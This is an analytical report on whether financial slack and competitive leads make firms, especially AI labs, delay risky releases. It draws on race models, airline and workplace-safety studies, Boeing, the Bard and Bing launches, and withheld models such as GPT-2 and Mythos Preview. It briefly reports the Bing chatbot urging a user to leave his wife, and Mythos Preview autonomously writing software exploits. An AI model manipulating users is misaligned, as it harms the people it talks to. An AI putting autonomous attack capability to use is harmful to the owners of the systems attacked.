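Qi claims that a faster firm releases even earlier, because its slower rival cannot credibly go first. This looks like a mistake. If the rival develops at half the speed, the leader releases at about 0.30 under Qi's formula. But by the paper's own definitions, the rival would rather come second than release before about 0.62, so the leader could earn more by waiting until just before then. Elsewhere Qi predicts that a firm with a large jump in capability will delay longer, which fits this correction better. Even so, a monopolist would wait until 2.40, so being twice as fast allows only a small part of that delay.

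A slower rival may also give its model away. Qi argues that the leader will then release sooner, to earn what it can before the free model makes it easier for customers to switch. Cheap open-weight models might shorten a delay in this way, although Qi supports the claim with a brief argument rather than a worked example. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi calls it preliminary. Its weakest assumption is that the first firm to release keeps its 70% no matter how poor its model is or how good its rival's later model is.

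### When a lead produces waiting

A leader waits when losing some of its lead would not hurt it much. The front-runner in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* pauses at a lead of 0.3 because it will probably still win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader in the middle range of danger has to let its rival catch up before both will slow down. The longer the lead, the longer this takes and the more profit the leader loses before the safe period begins. With the numbers used earlier and a constant λ of 0.9, a leader at the safety line waits if it is 0.1 ahead but races forever if it is more than about 0.29 ahead. It waits regardless of the length of its lead only when λ is above the higher cutoff.

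The leader's expectations of its rival can matter as much as the size of its lead. The leader has more reason to wait if it can see the rival's progress and expects the rival to slow down in return. Rushing ahead becomes more attractive if a small extra lead would secure most of the market for good, or if the leader thinks the rival is careless and will launch anyway. The leader also rushes if safety research is so far behind that a pause would barely reduce the danger.

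Most of these models include some form of profit, but none includes a firm's cash reserves.

| Model | Money in the model | Effect of a longer lead |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Profits at every moment | Can make the leader race, if the danger is moderate |
| Tan | Value of the AI, less the cost of deploying it | None, because the players start level |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | None | The leader is more likely to pause and the laggard to race |
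| *To regulate or not* | Income in each round and a final prize | None, because the players start level |
| Gan | A final prize and a stake that survivors keep | None, because the labs start level |
| Qi | Profits from release | Earlier release, by Qi's account, but later by the corrected reasoning |

No firm in these later race models can go bankrupt or fail to pay for its computing power. The models can show that profits change how much a firm wants to wait, but not whether a leader that wants to wait needs spare cash to do so.

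## In other fields, do money and a lack of rivals make people more careful?

No firm in the race models runs out of cash, but real airlines, factories and banks sometimes do. Economists have used their records to test whether firms become less careful when money is short or competition increases. They have two main explanations for such a link. A firm that is short of cash may cut spending that brings benefits only later, as safety spending often does. And a firm that expects large future profits has a reason to avoid risks, because an accident that ruined it would cost it those profits. Both can apply to the same firm, such as a young AI lab that is short of cash today but expects large profits later.

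### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She counted each airline's accidents, meaning events that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. She then compared them with the airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, in the previous year. She did not use the same year's margin because an accident itself costs money. Her model was

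expected accidents = departures × exp(*b* × margin + other factors)

The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of international flights and the year.

Rose estimated *b* at −0.97. If an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation), it could expect about 7% fewer accidents. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, so that is about one fewer every ten years. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.54, and is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

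The effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. This makes it less likely that some airlines simply have good managers who produce both profits and safety, although an airline can change its managers too. From these comparisons, her coefficients imply the following effects of a margin 5 percentage points higher. (An incident is a hazardous event that doesn't end in an accident.)

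| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Medium | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Large | 3% fewer (could be chance) | 4% more |

The differences between airlines of different sizes could be due to chance in the accident data but not in the incident data. But incidents are a less reliable measure, because airlines may not report them. To explain the differences, Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may watch them more closely. If the reason is access to money, a lab that investors are eager to fund could be as careful as a profitable one even while it makes losses.

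Earlier studies, including one by Devra Golbe in 1986, had found little connection between profits and accidents. Rose thought their samples were too small. Golbe looked at 11 airlines over two four-year periods. At the average rate in Rose's data, 11 airlines would have about 59 accidents in four years. Chance alone would often change that number by about 8, while a 7% improvement in safety would lower it by only 4.

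Other results are mixed. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports some evidence that profitability affects accidents, but finds no effect in tests that consider only those two variables. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction.

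Workplace injuries show a similar pattern. According to the blog The Pump Handle, Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found higher injury rates at companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that easily beat them or missed them completely. This may be because a manager close to a target can reach it by cutting a little from safety, while one far above or below it has less reason to try. If so, a profitable company can still be under pressure to cut corners.

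### When cash is short

Safety spending pays off slowly, through fewer stoppages, injuries and lawsuits. Serious accidents are also rare, so managers find it hard to show investors what the spending achieved. A company that needs cash this year may therefore cut safety spending that would eventually pay for itself. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) tested this idea with injury records from 2002 to 2009, covering about 25,000 American workplaces that belonged to 2,251 companies.

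Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at companies with more debt. If a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points relative to its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. This weakens the argument that financial slack makes companies more careful, since a company would use cash to pay for a delay. But a company with plenty of cash may have little slack if it also owes a lot.

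To test for cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, the United States let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies whose debts happened to be due found it hard to borrow again. When oil prices rose in the 2000s, oil companies had more cash to spend on their other businesses.

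In all three cases, injuries fell at workplaces whose parent companies gained cash, or rose at those whose parent companies lost it, compared with similar workplaces. The change after the tax cut was about 2.4% of the average injury rate. Cohn and Wardlaw then estimated that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow would change the injury rate by between 8.4% and 11.9%. The 11.9% estimate, from the financial crisis, looks too high, because the coefficient they report implies about 9%.

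Each test has weaknesses. In the oil price test, only 150 workplaces at 19 companies gained. In the crisis test, injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the crisis. The tax cut gives the cleanest comparison, but its result lost statistical significance in one of two checks that compared workplaces within the same industry. Cohn and Wardlaw put more weight on the agreement between the three tests than on any one of them.

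Pressure from lenders may have the same effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports more injuries after companies break the terms of their loans and lenders intervene. But in a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw, who mention this study, point out that its sample was small, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking any rules.

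A lab that delays a release faces a similar choice, because it gives up income now for a benefit that may come later or never be visible. If the model would have been safe anyway, the lab has lost that income for nothing and may never find out.

### Having something to lose

Banks offer evidence about future profits. Suppose that a bank's owners can take a gamble that earns them an extra *G* if it succeeds but destroys the bank with probability *q*. If the bank survives, they also keep its future profits, worth *F*. They gain by gambling if

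(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *F*

If a gamble has a 90% chance of earning a bank $50 million and a 10% chance of destroying it, the expected gain is $45 million. Owners who expect future profits worth $1 billion decline, because their expected loss is $100 million. If new competitors reduce those profits to $300 million, the expected loss falls to $30 million and the owners take the gamble, even if the bank has as much cash as before.

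Economists call *F* the bank's charter value, because a bank needs a charter, or licence, to earn these profits. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used charter value to explain why American banks got into serious trouble in the 1980s after almost fifty fairly quiet years. The government insured their deposits and charged them the same rate however much risk they took, so depositors had little reason to avoid a reckless bank. Keeley proposed that banks had still been careful because their charters were valuable, and that competition then eroded this value.

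The working-paper version of Keeley's study used data from 85 large banking firms between 1970 and 1986. According to *Sources of Bank Charter Values*, he measured charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. He found that bank risk increased as charter values fell. Later studies have had mixed results, and risky loans can also cause a low market value, rather than result from it.

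Airlines may behave similarly. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, argue that debt can make an airline safer by improving its investment decisions, but can also make it less safe by creating moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when someone else would bear much of the loss. Owners of an airline close to bankruptcy, for example, have little left to lose. In their accident data, the effect on investment was stronger for financially healthy airlines, while moral hazard was stronger for airlines in difficulty.

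Future profits make a firm careful only if being careful protects those profits. A bank that declines a gamble usually keeps its customers, but an AI lab that delays a release may lose its customers to a rival, in which case the hope of large profits is a reason to hurry. Gan's race model therefore distinguishes between the prize for winning and the stake that a lab keeps no matter who wins.

### What rivals do to quality

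In 1978 the United States began to remove its controls on airline fares and routes, and many new airlines entered the market. Rose found that accidents did not become more common. The average accident rate in the ten years after deregulation was less than half that of the ten years before. Aircraft were improving throughout this period and the FAA still enforced its safety rules, so competition may have done some harm to safety, but not enough to reverse the fall in the accident rate.

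Competition has a clearer effect in science, where being first matters more. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective measures of each structure's quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and teams finished these structures faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This suggests that competition caused much of the rushed work, because any extra difficulty in the proteins would have affected both groups.

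Rivals can also lower standards by giving customers somewhere else to go. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, even though other people had to breathe the exhaust. Competition may therefore make AI labs more careful if customers want safer models, but less careful if they prefer models with fewer restrictions.

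### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing rushed in 2011, even though it made a profit of about $4 billion that year and had only one major rival, Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus had announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, which would have taken longer than updating an existing one. In July 2011 American Airlines, an important Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets. By the end of August Boeing had decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead.

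The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that pressure to compete with the A320neo was one of the causes. Boeing had also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was needed.

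Boeing could have afforded more time, and it had a lot to lose. Regulators grounded the aircraft for more than a year and a half, and in 2019 the company made its first annual loss in over two decades. Money and valuable future business were therefore not enough to make it careful. The case provides less evidence about the effect of a lead, because Boeing was behind Airbus in offering a more efficient aircraft. As in the basic race model, one close rival was enough to create pressure. Google and Microsoft were also very profitable, and they hurried to release chatbots in early 2023.

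Boeing's decision is a single case, and people study it because it ended badly, so it can't show how often profitable companies rush. Much of the hurry was in choosing a quicker design, since the company still took almost six years to bring the 737 MAX into service.

### From airlines to AI labs

Money doesn't look like a precondition for safety. Airlines and factories with less money were somewhat less safe, usually by a few percent, but they didn't abandon safety. The small airlines in Rose's incident data made an average operating loss of 0.8% of revenue between 1981 and 1986, and they still had to maintain their aircraft. A long release delay may depend more on money than maintenance does, because a lab that can't pay its bills can't keep waiting. None of these studies of money measured whether a firm postponed a product.

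Nobody could repeat Rose's study with AI labs today. Her data covered nearly 1,000 accidents over thirty years. Only a few companies have built frontier models, and for a much shorter time, so an effect of 7% would be impossible to detect. Minor AI failures are common enough to count, but they may be a poor guide to the rare disasters that labs worry about most.

Airlines and factories also bear much of the cost of their own accidents. An airline can lose an aircraft and pay more for insurance, and workers may demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each injury costs a company $99,000. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. Unless a court or regulator makes it pay, a profitable lab may have less to lose from such an attack than an airline has from a crash.

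US airlines must meet the FAA's standards no matter how little they earn. A shortage of cash can affect how well they comply and how much they do beyond the minimum, but the FAA can punish an airline that falls below that minimum. AI developers still decide for themselves how much testing most releases need, so financial pressure could reduce their caution more than it did among airlines.

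## Why did profitable incumbents hurry after ChatGPT?

In the winter of 2022–23, Google and Microsoft faced a choice that the studies of airlines and factories didn't measure, which was whether a rich company will postpone a product. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a profit of $60.0 billion for 2022 and $73.8 billion for 2023. It ended 2022 with $113.7 billion in cash and securities, according to The National (2024). Microsoft made a profit of more than $72 billion in each of its financial years ending in June 2022 and June 2023. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY23 Q4* lists cash and short-term investments of $104.8 billion at the end of the first year and $111.3 billion at the end of the second.

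Google's reserves alone could have covered more than nine years of delay at a billion dollars a month, ten times the monthly cost for the hypothetical Labs A and B. If spare cash makes a company patient, Google should have been among the most patient in the industry, and it was until the end of 2022.

### The chatbots Google held back

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017. In 2020 the company announced a chatbot called Meena but judged it too risky to release, according to three people quoted in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. It then built a more capable system, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). In August 2022 it let some users try LaMDA through an app, but only in structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

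Staff asked about this caution at a company meeting in early December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out. One popular question was whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to trust its answers. According to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He also said the technology wasn't ready for a broad launch, and mentioned factual errors, bias and toxic answers.

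Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A single answer leaves much less room for advertisements than a search page with many links. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023) explains that Google might also be liable for a chatbot's answer if it was harmful or copied. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, thought Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

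So Google held LaMDA back only partly for safety, and it may have been about to release it. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned a full release by the end of 2022. Still, Google had a product it considered too unreliable for the public, and it could afford to keep such products in-house for at least two years.

### From "code red" to Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's agenda changed completely in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Pichai ordered a range of AI products to be ready as soon as possible. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed the safety of Google's products. He told them to fast-track AI projects, but some replied that they would keep to their safety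 standards.

By 21 December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red", and one executive called the company's response to chatbots make-or-break (Hemmadi, 2022, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*). That same month, Pichai and Dean had explained to staff why Google should be careful.

The change soon reached Google's review process, which scored each product on its readiness in several categories. In December Jen Gennai, who led the team that applied the company's AI principles, told her staff that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might now be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The article is a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 18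 current and former workers. In January an internal presentation outlined a proposed "green lane" for faster reviews and Google's plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented on Twitter that this obviously meant accepting more risk.

Google announced Bard, an "experimental" chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. Two days later, reporters noticed that Bard had wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope, in an advertisement, with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken that picture in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). That loss was far more than its profit for the whole of 2022.

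The fall in Google's share price gave the company reasons both to be more careful and to move faster. An analyst blamed the mistake on a rushed announcement. But investors were also disappointed that Google hadn't explained when it would add its chatbot to search, a day after Microsoft had shown a search engine that already included one.

Many Google staff wanted more time. Employees who tested Bard found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and that some of its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking the company not to launch it, and many agreed that its answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

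In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. According to people familiar with the process, Gennai removed their recommendation and played down the risks. She disputed this account. She said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, that she had added risks to their document, and that senior leaders had then approved a limited launch. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

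The pressure continued after the launch. Victor reports in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told the Bard team to work at "Bard speed". Lawyers could review a new feature in a day, and engineers prepared features in a week that would previously have taken a quarter.

### Microsoft and the Bing chatbot

Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI since 2019, moved first, putting OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Microsoft too had warnings from its own staff. In 2022, ethicists and other employees wrote that the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that got facts wrong.

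The chatbot soon surprised the public with hostile replies in some long conversations. In a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a newspaper columnist, it produced messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, the company limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. It began to relax these limits within a week.

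Microsoft was also cutting back the staff who might have objected. The previous October it had moved most members of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups, and in mid-March it laid off the rest. Natasha Crampton, its head of responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing. A shortage of money doesn't easily explain the cuts, since Microsoft made a profit of $20.1 billion in the April–June quarter alone, according to AIwire's *Microsoft Releases Quarterly Financial Results* (2023).

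Microsoft executives believed that being first would matter for years. In an internal email that March, quoted by Communications Today, Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about problems that Microsoft could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run, and that its head start may be only a few weeks.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said openly that he wanted Google to respond. He called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Business Today, 2023). In the race models, the leader is worse off when a rival speeds up, but Nadella, as the challenger in search, welcomed a response from Google.

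### More money, more to defend

A bank with valuable future profits can protect them by declining a gamble. Before ChatGPT, Google could do the same by keeping LaMDA in-house. Afterwards, its leaders feared that waiting would itself put the search business at risk. Gebru said in January 2023 that Google might now see "a threat to their core business, so maybe they should take a risk."

Her point fits into a short formula. Let *F* be the value of the existing business and *G* the direct gain from releasing a chatbot now. Let *q* be the chance that a bad launch ruins the existing business, and *r* the chance that waiting ruins it. The company gains by releasing if

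*G* > (*q* − *r*) × *F*

Suppose, for illustration, that the existing business is worth $1 trillion, the direct gain is $10 billion and a bad launch has a 3% chance of ruining the business. If waiting is safe, *r* is 0 and the right-hand side is $30 billion, so the company holds the chatbot back. If a rival then appears and the company raises its estimate of *r* to 5%, the right-hand side becomes −$20 billion and the company releases. Doubling *F*, the value of the existing business, would make the company more reluctant to release before the rival appeared and more eager to release afterwards. A start-up with no existing business has an *F* of zero and releases in both cases. The formula doesn't include the company's cash reserves.

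Google's behaviour changed a great deal with little change in its finances. Its cash and securities fell only slightly during 2023, to $110.9 billion. In a comparison of Google with itself over time, like Rose's for airlines, the competition changed most between the autumn of 2022 and the following spring.

Alphabet's shares lost about 40% of their value in 2022, advertisers were spending less, and in January 2023 the company announced 12,000 job cuts. A defender of the argument about money could say that Google was therefore less comfortable than its accounts suggest, since investors can put pressure on a rich company's managers. But the company chose to cut those jobs, and there is no sign that it would have struggled to pay its bills if it had released Bard in the summer.

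The mechanism fits Microsoft less well. Bing was "little-used" (Bass, 2023), so Microsoft had little search income to lose. Nadella pointed out that any profit from search would be extra for Microsoft, while Google had to defend all of its own. In search, Microsoft was closer to the start-up in the formula, except that it could spend billions on challenging Google. It did have a large office software business to protect, which Nadella also expected the new technology to reshape.

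A profitable company can therefore use its money to speed up a release as easily as to delay one. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that Google panicked and spent its cash reserves on an arms race that hurts its own business. The damage to its business looks doubtful, because Google's search revenue grew from $42.6 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to $48.0 billion a year later, according to Alphabet.

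That growth also suggests that Google overestimated the danger of waiting, at least in the short run. Nadella later attributed his challenge to Google to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Despite its late start, Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, had 900 million regular users by May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Nobody can say how Google would have done if it had waited longer. But companies act on the threat they perceive at the time, and in December 2022 Google's leaders thought it was severe.

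Neither company was short of money, so their hurry shows that money isn't enough to make a company cautious, but not that it's unnecessary. The hurry also gives some support to the view that a lead matters most. Google stopped waiting once a rival had a popular product, even though Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought the technology behind ChatGPT wasn't necessarily better than Google's. Boeing had likewise stopped considering a new aircraft once Airbus offered airlines a more efficient one.

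### Whether the risks were acceptable

Google and Microsoft may have judged the risks to be small rather than acted recklessly. Both limited their first releases and built filters against hate speech and other obvious harms. Some Google employees thought the company had done enough testing and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. ChatGPT was already available to anyone, so one more chatbot with similar faults added less danger than the first.

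Waiting for a reliable chatbot could also have taken years. When an interviewer asked Pichai in April 2023 about Bard's invented answers, he said that nobody in the field had solved the problem (Murray, 2023). Some AI developers believe they can discover many real-world harms only by releasing a system and watching how people use it. Bing's long conversations support this view, since Microsoft found the problem with them after the public release and reduced it within days.

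No disaster followed either launch. The best-known results were a wrong answer about a telescope and some disturbing conversations. This is some evidence in favor of the decisions to launch, but a good outcome can't prove that a decision was careful. The subtler harms that reviewers had warned about, such as users becoming too dependent on a chatbot or too attached to it, are also hard to count.

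Timing is the bigger problem for this explanation. In December Dean said the technology wasn't ready for a broad launch, and in March Google launched it, though at first only to some users. Google had three more months to improve the product, and it had also seen millions of people put up with ChatGPT's mistakes. According to employees, Google's leaders decided that the public might forgive Bard's faults too if they called it an experiment. That was a sensible reason to worry less about Google's reputation, but the public's tolerance didn't make bad advice on scuba diving less dangerous to divers, and lowering the required fairness score didn't make the product fairer.

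The launches were probably acceptable risks, in that little went wrong, but the companies changed their view of what was acceptable because a rival had launched first. It is harder to infer from this how they would treat a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The chatbots of 2023 could embarrass their makers and mislead their users, and a company may well take more care when it expects worse harm.

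### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two years later, Alphabet was even more profitable, earning just over $100 billion in 2024. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and within days made it free to users of its chatbot app. Google had not yet published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety test results. Google and other companies had promised governments that they would publish this kind of information, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

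Critics accused Google of putting speed ahead of transparency. The company replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release. Experts complained that the card contained little information and left out the results of tests under Google's own framework for severe risks. Google published a fuller version at the end of April. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

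As with Bard, Google called a product "experimental" when a very large number of people could use it. The label doesn't protect those people from the model's faults, though it may be fair when a company is still changing the model.

A late model card is weaker evidence of haste than a skipped safety test. If Google had finished its safety tests before the release, as it said, the delay mainly hurt outsiders, who had no way to check. Writing up finished tests takes a few weeks of staff time, which Alphabet could easily afford, so a lack of money doesn't explain the delay. Google hadn't fallen behind this time either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the top of several public rankings. The case is close to a rushed launch by a company with both money and a lead, but it doesn't fully qualify, because OpenAI released a strong competitor, o3, about three weeks later, and nobody has shown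 that Google had reason to think its model unsafe.

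## What have AI labs done with a lead when they had one?

Google hurried because it thought it had fallen behind. OpenAI and Anthropic had far less money than Google, but each has held back two models that seemed to be ahead. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2022, and Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs and mostly stay on the subject. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI at first published only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then OpenAI had seen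 no strong evidence of misuse.

In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi attributes OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 to a general precautionary principle, since the company didn't know what would happen once anyone could produce text on demand. He thinks the delay was reasonable at the time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI's lead lasted about six months. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The same month, Nvidia announced a model with more than five times as many parameters. OpenAI still withheld its full model for another two and a half months.

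Delaying GPT-2 cost OpenAI almost no income because it had no product to sell in 2019, and its researchers could carry on with the next model. The lab lived on donations and, from July, had the promise of $1 billion from Microsoft. The delay also brought OpenAI a lot of attention. Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, treats the GPT-2 warning as the first in a long series that helped AI companies advertise themselves.

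### The first Claude

Anthropic had trained its first Claude by the summer of 2022 and released it in March 2023. Amodei puts the delay at roughly six months and has said that Anthropic waited because it had doubts about the model's safety and did not want to start a race.

Anthropic was less than two years old and had hardly any revenue, but it had raised about $700 million from investors, most of it in April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried led the April round, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. Anthropic continued to delay its release even though it had no profits and had lost its largest investor.

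It is less clear whether Anthropic had a lead. No company offered the public a comparable chatbot until ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so Anthropic gave up a chance to be first to market. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August, and Anthropic probably never had the best model.

Anthropic also waited for more than three months after ChatGPT appeared, when it could no longer avoid a race by staying quiet. It spent some of that time testing Claude with a few partner companies. As a small company, it may also have needed the time to hire staff and find enough chips for a public product. Before ChatGPT, nobody had shown that huge numbers of people wanted a chatbot. Its popularity surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic may not have realized how much it was giving up. The evidence for Anthropic's motives comes almost entirely from its own leaders, who explained them in public after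 the race had started.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic released Claude and about seven months after GPT-4 was trained. OpenAI says it spent six of those months on safety work and iteration, and it asked outside experts to look for dangerous abilities. The iteration included commercial work too, since the training that taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests also taught it to follow ordinary instructions, which made it easier to sell.

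Some of the public used GPT-4 before its official release. On release day, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 all along, so the chatbot that told Kevin Roose to leave his wife in February was an early version of the model OpenAI was still preparing. While it held GPT-4 back, OpenAI also started a rush by launching ChatGPT, which used an older model.

Before the release, OpenAI asked forecasters how its choices might speed up the race between AI developers. They expected that delaying another six months or launching more quietly would slow the race, according to the safety document OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI didn't take the extra six months.

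OpenAI's lead would have allowed it to delay GPT-4 longer. Rivals had no clear match for the model until early 2024, when Google released Gemini Ultra and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Counting from the end of training, OpenAI was about a year and a half ahead, and it used seven months of that before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. But it couldn't have known then how long its lead would last, and Google was rushing to launch Bard. OpenAI was reportedly losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but Microsoft had announced a further investment of several billion dollars that January, so a lack of cash didn't stop it from waiting longer.

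### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026 Anthropic had much more to sell and much more money. It raised $30 billion from investors in February. On February 24 it gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview, after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. This was Anthropic's first such review, according to its *System Card* (2026). In tests, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write working attacks on them, without human help.

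The public heard about Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 26 March, after the company had accidentally exposed draft announcements. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "being deliberate about how we release it". On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, and instead offered it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

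The company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the policy.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of users.

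The delay of Mythos Preview lasted 15 weeks if counted from the first internal use, or nine weeks if counted from the April announcement. Nine weeks is the more cautious figure because labs always spend some time testing and improving a model before they sell it, and an early version of Mythos Preview was much worse at writing attacks than the April one.

Government action also interrupted access after the June launch. Notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that Mythos 5 became unavailable, and that Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations once the government had approved and lifted export controls. Any time that Mythos 5 or Fable 5 spent offline for this reason doesn't count toward the nine or 15 weeks, because the delay wasn't voluntary.

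### How much of its lead Anthropic gave up

On 21 October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post on X. Replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). One was holding back Mythos. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. He thought it would have been "much more economically rational" to release the model to everyone (quoted in Zvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

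Results from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, seem at first to contradict him, because Anthropic's lead on one of its tests lasted only a few weeks. AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, that takes 32 steps to take over. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete it, in three out of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

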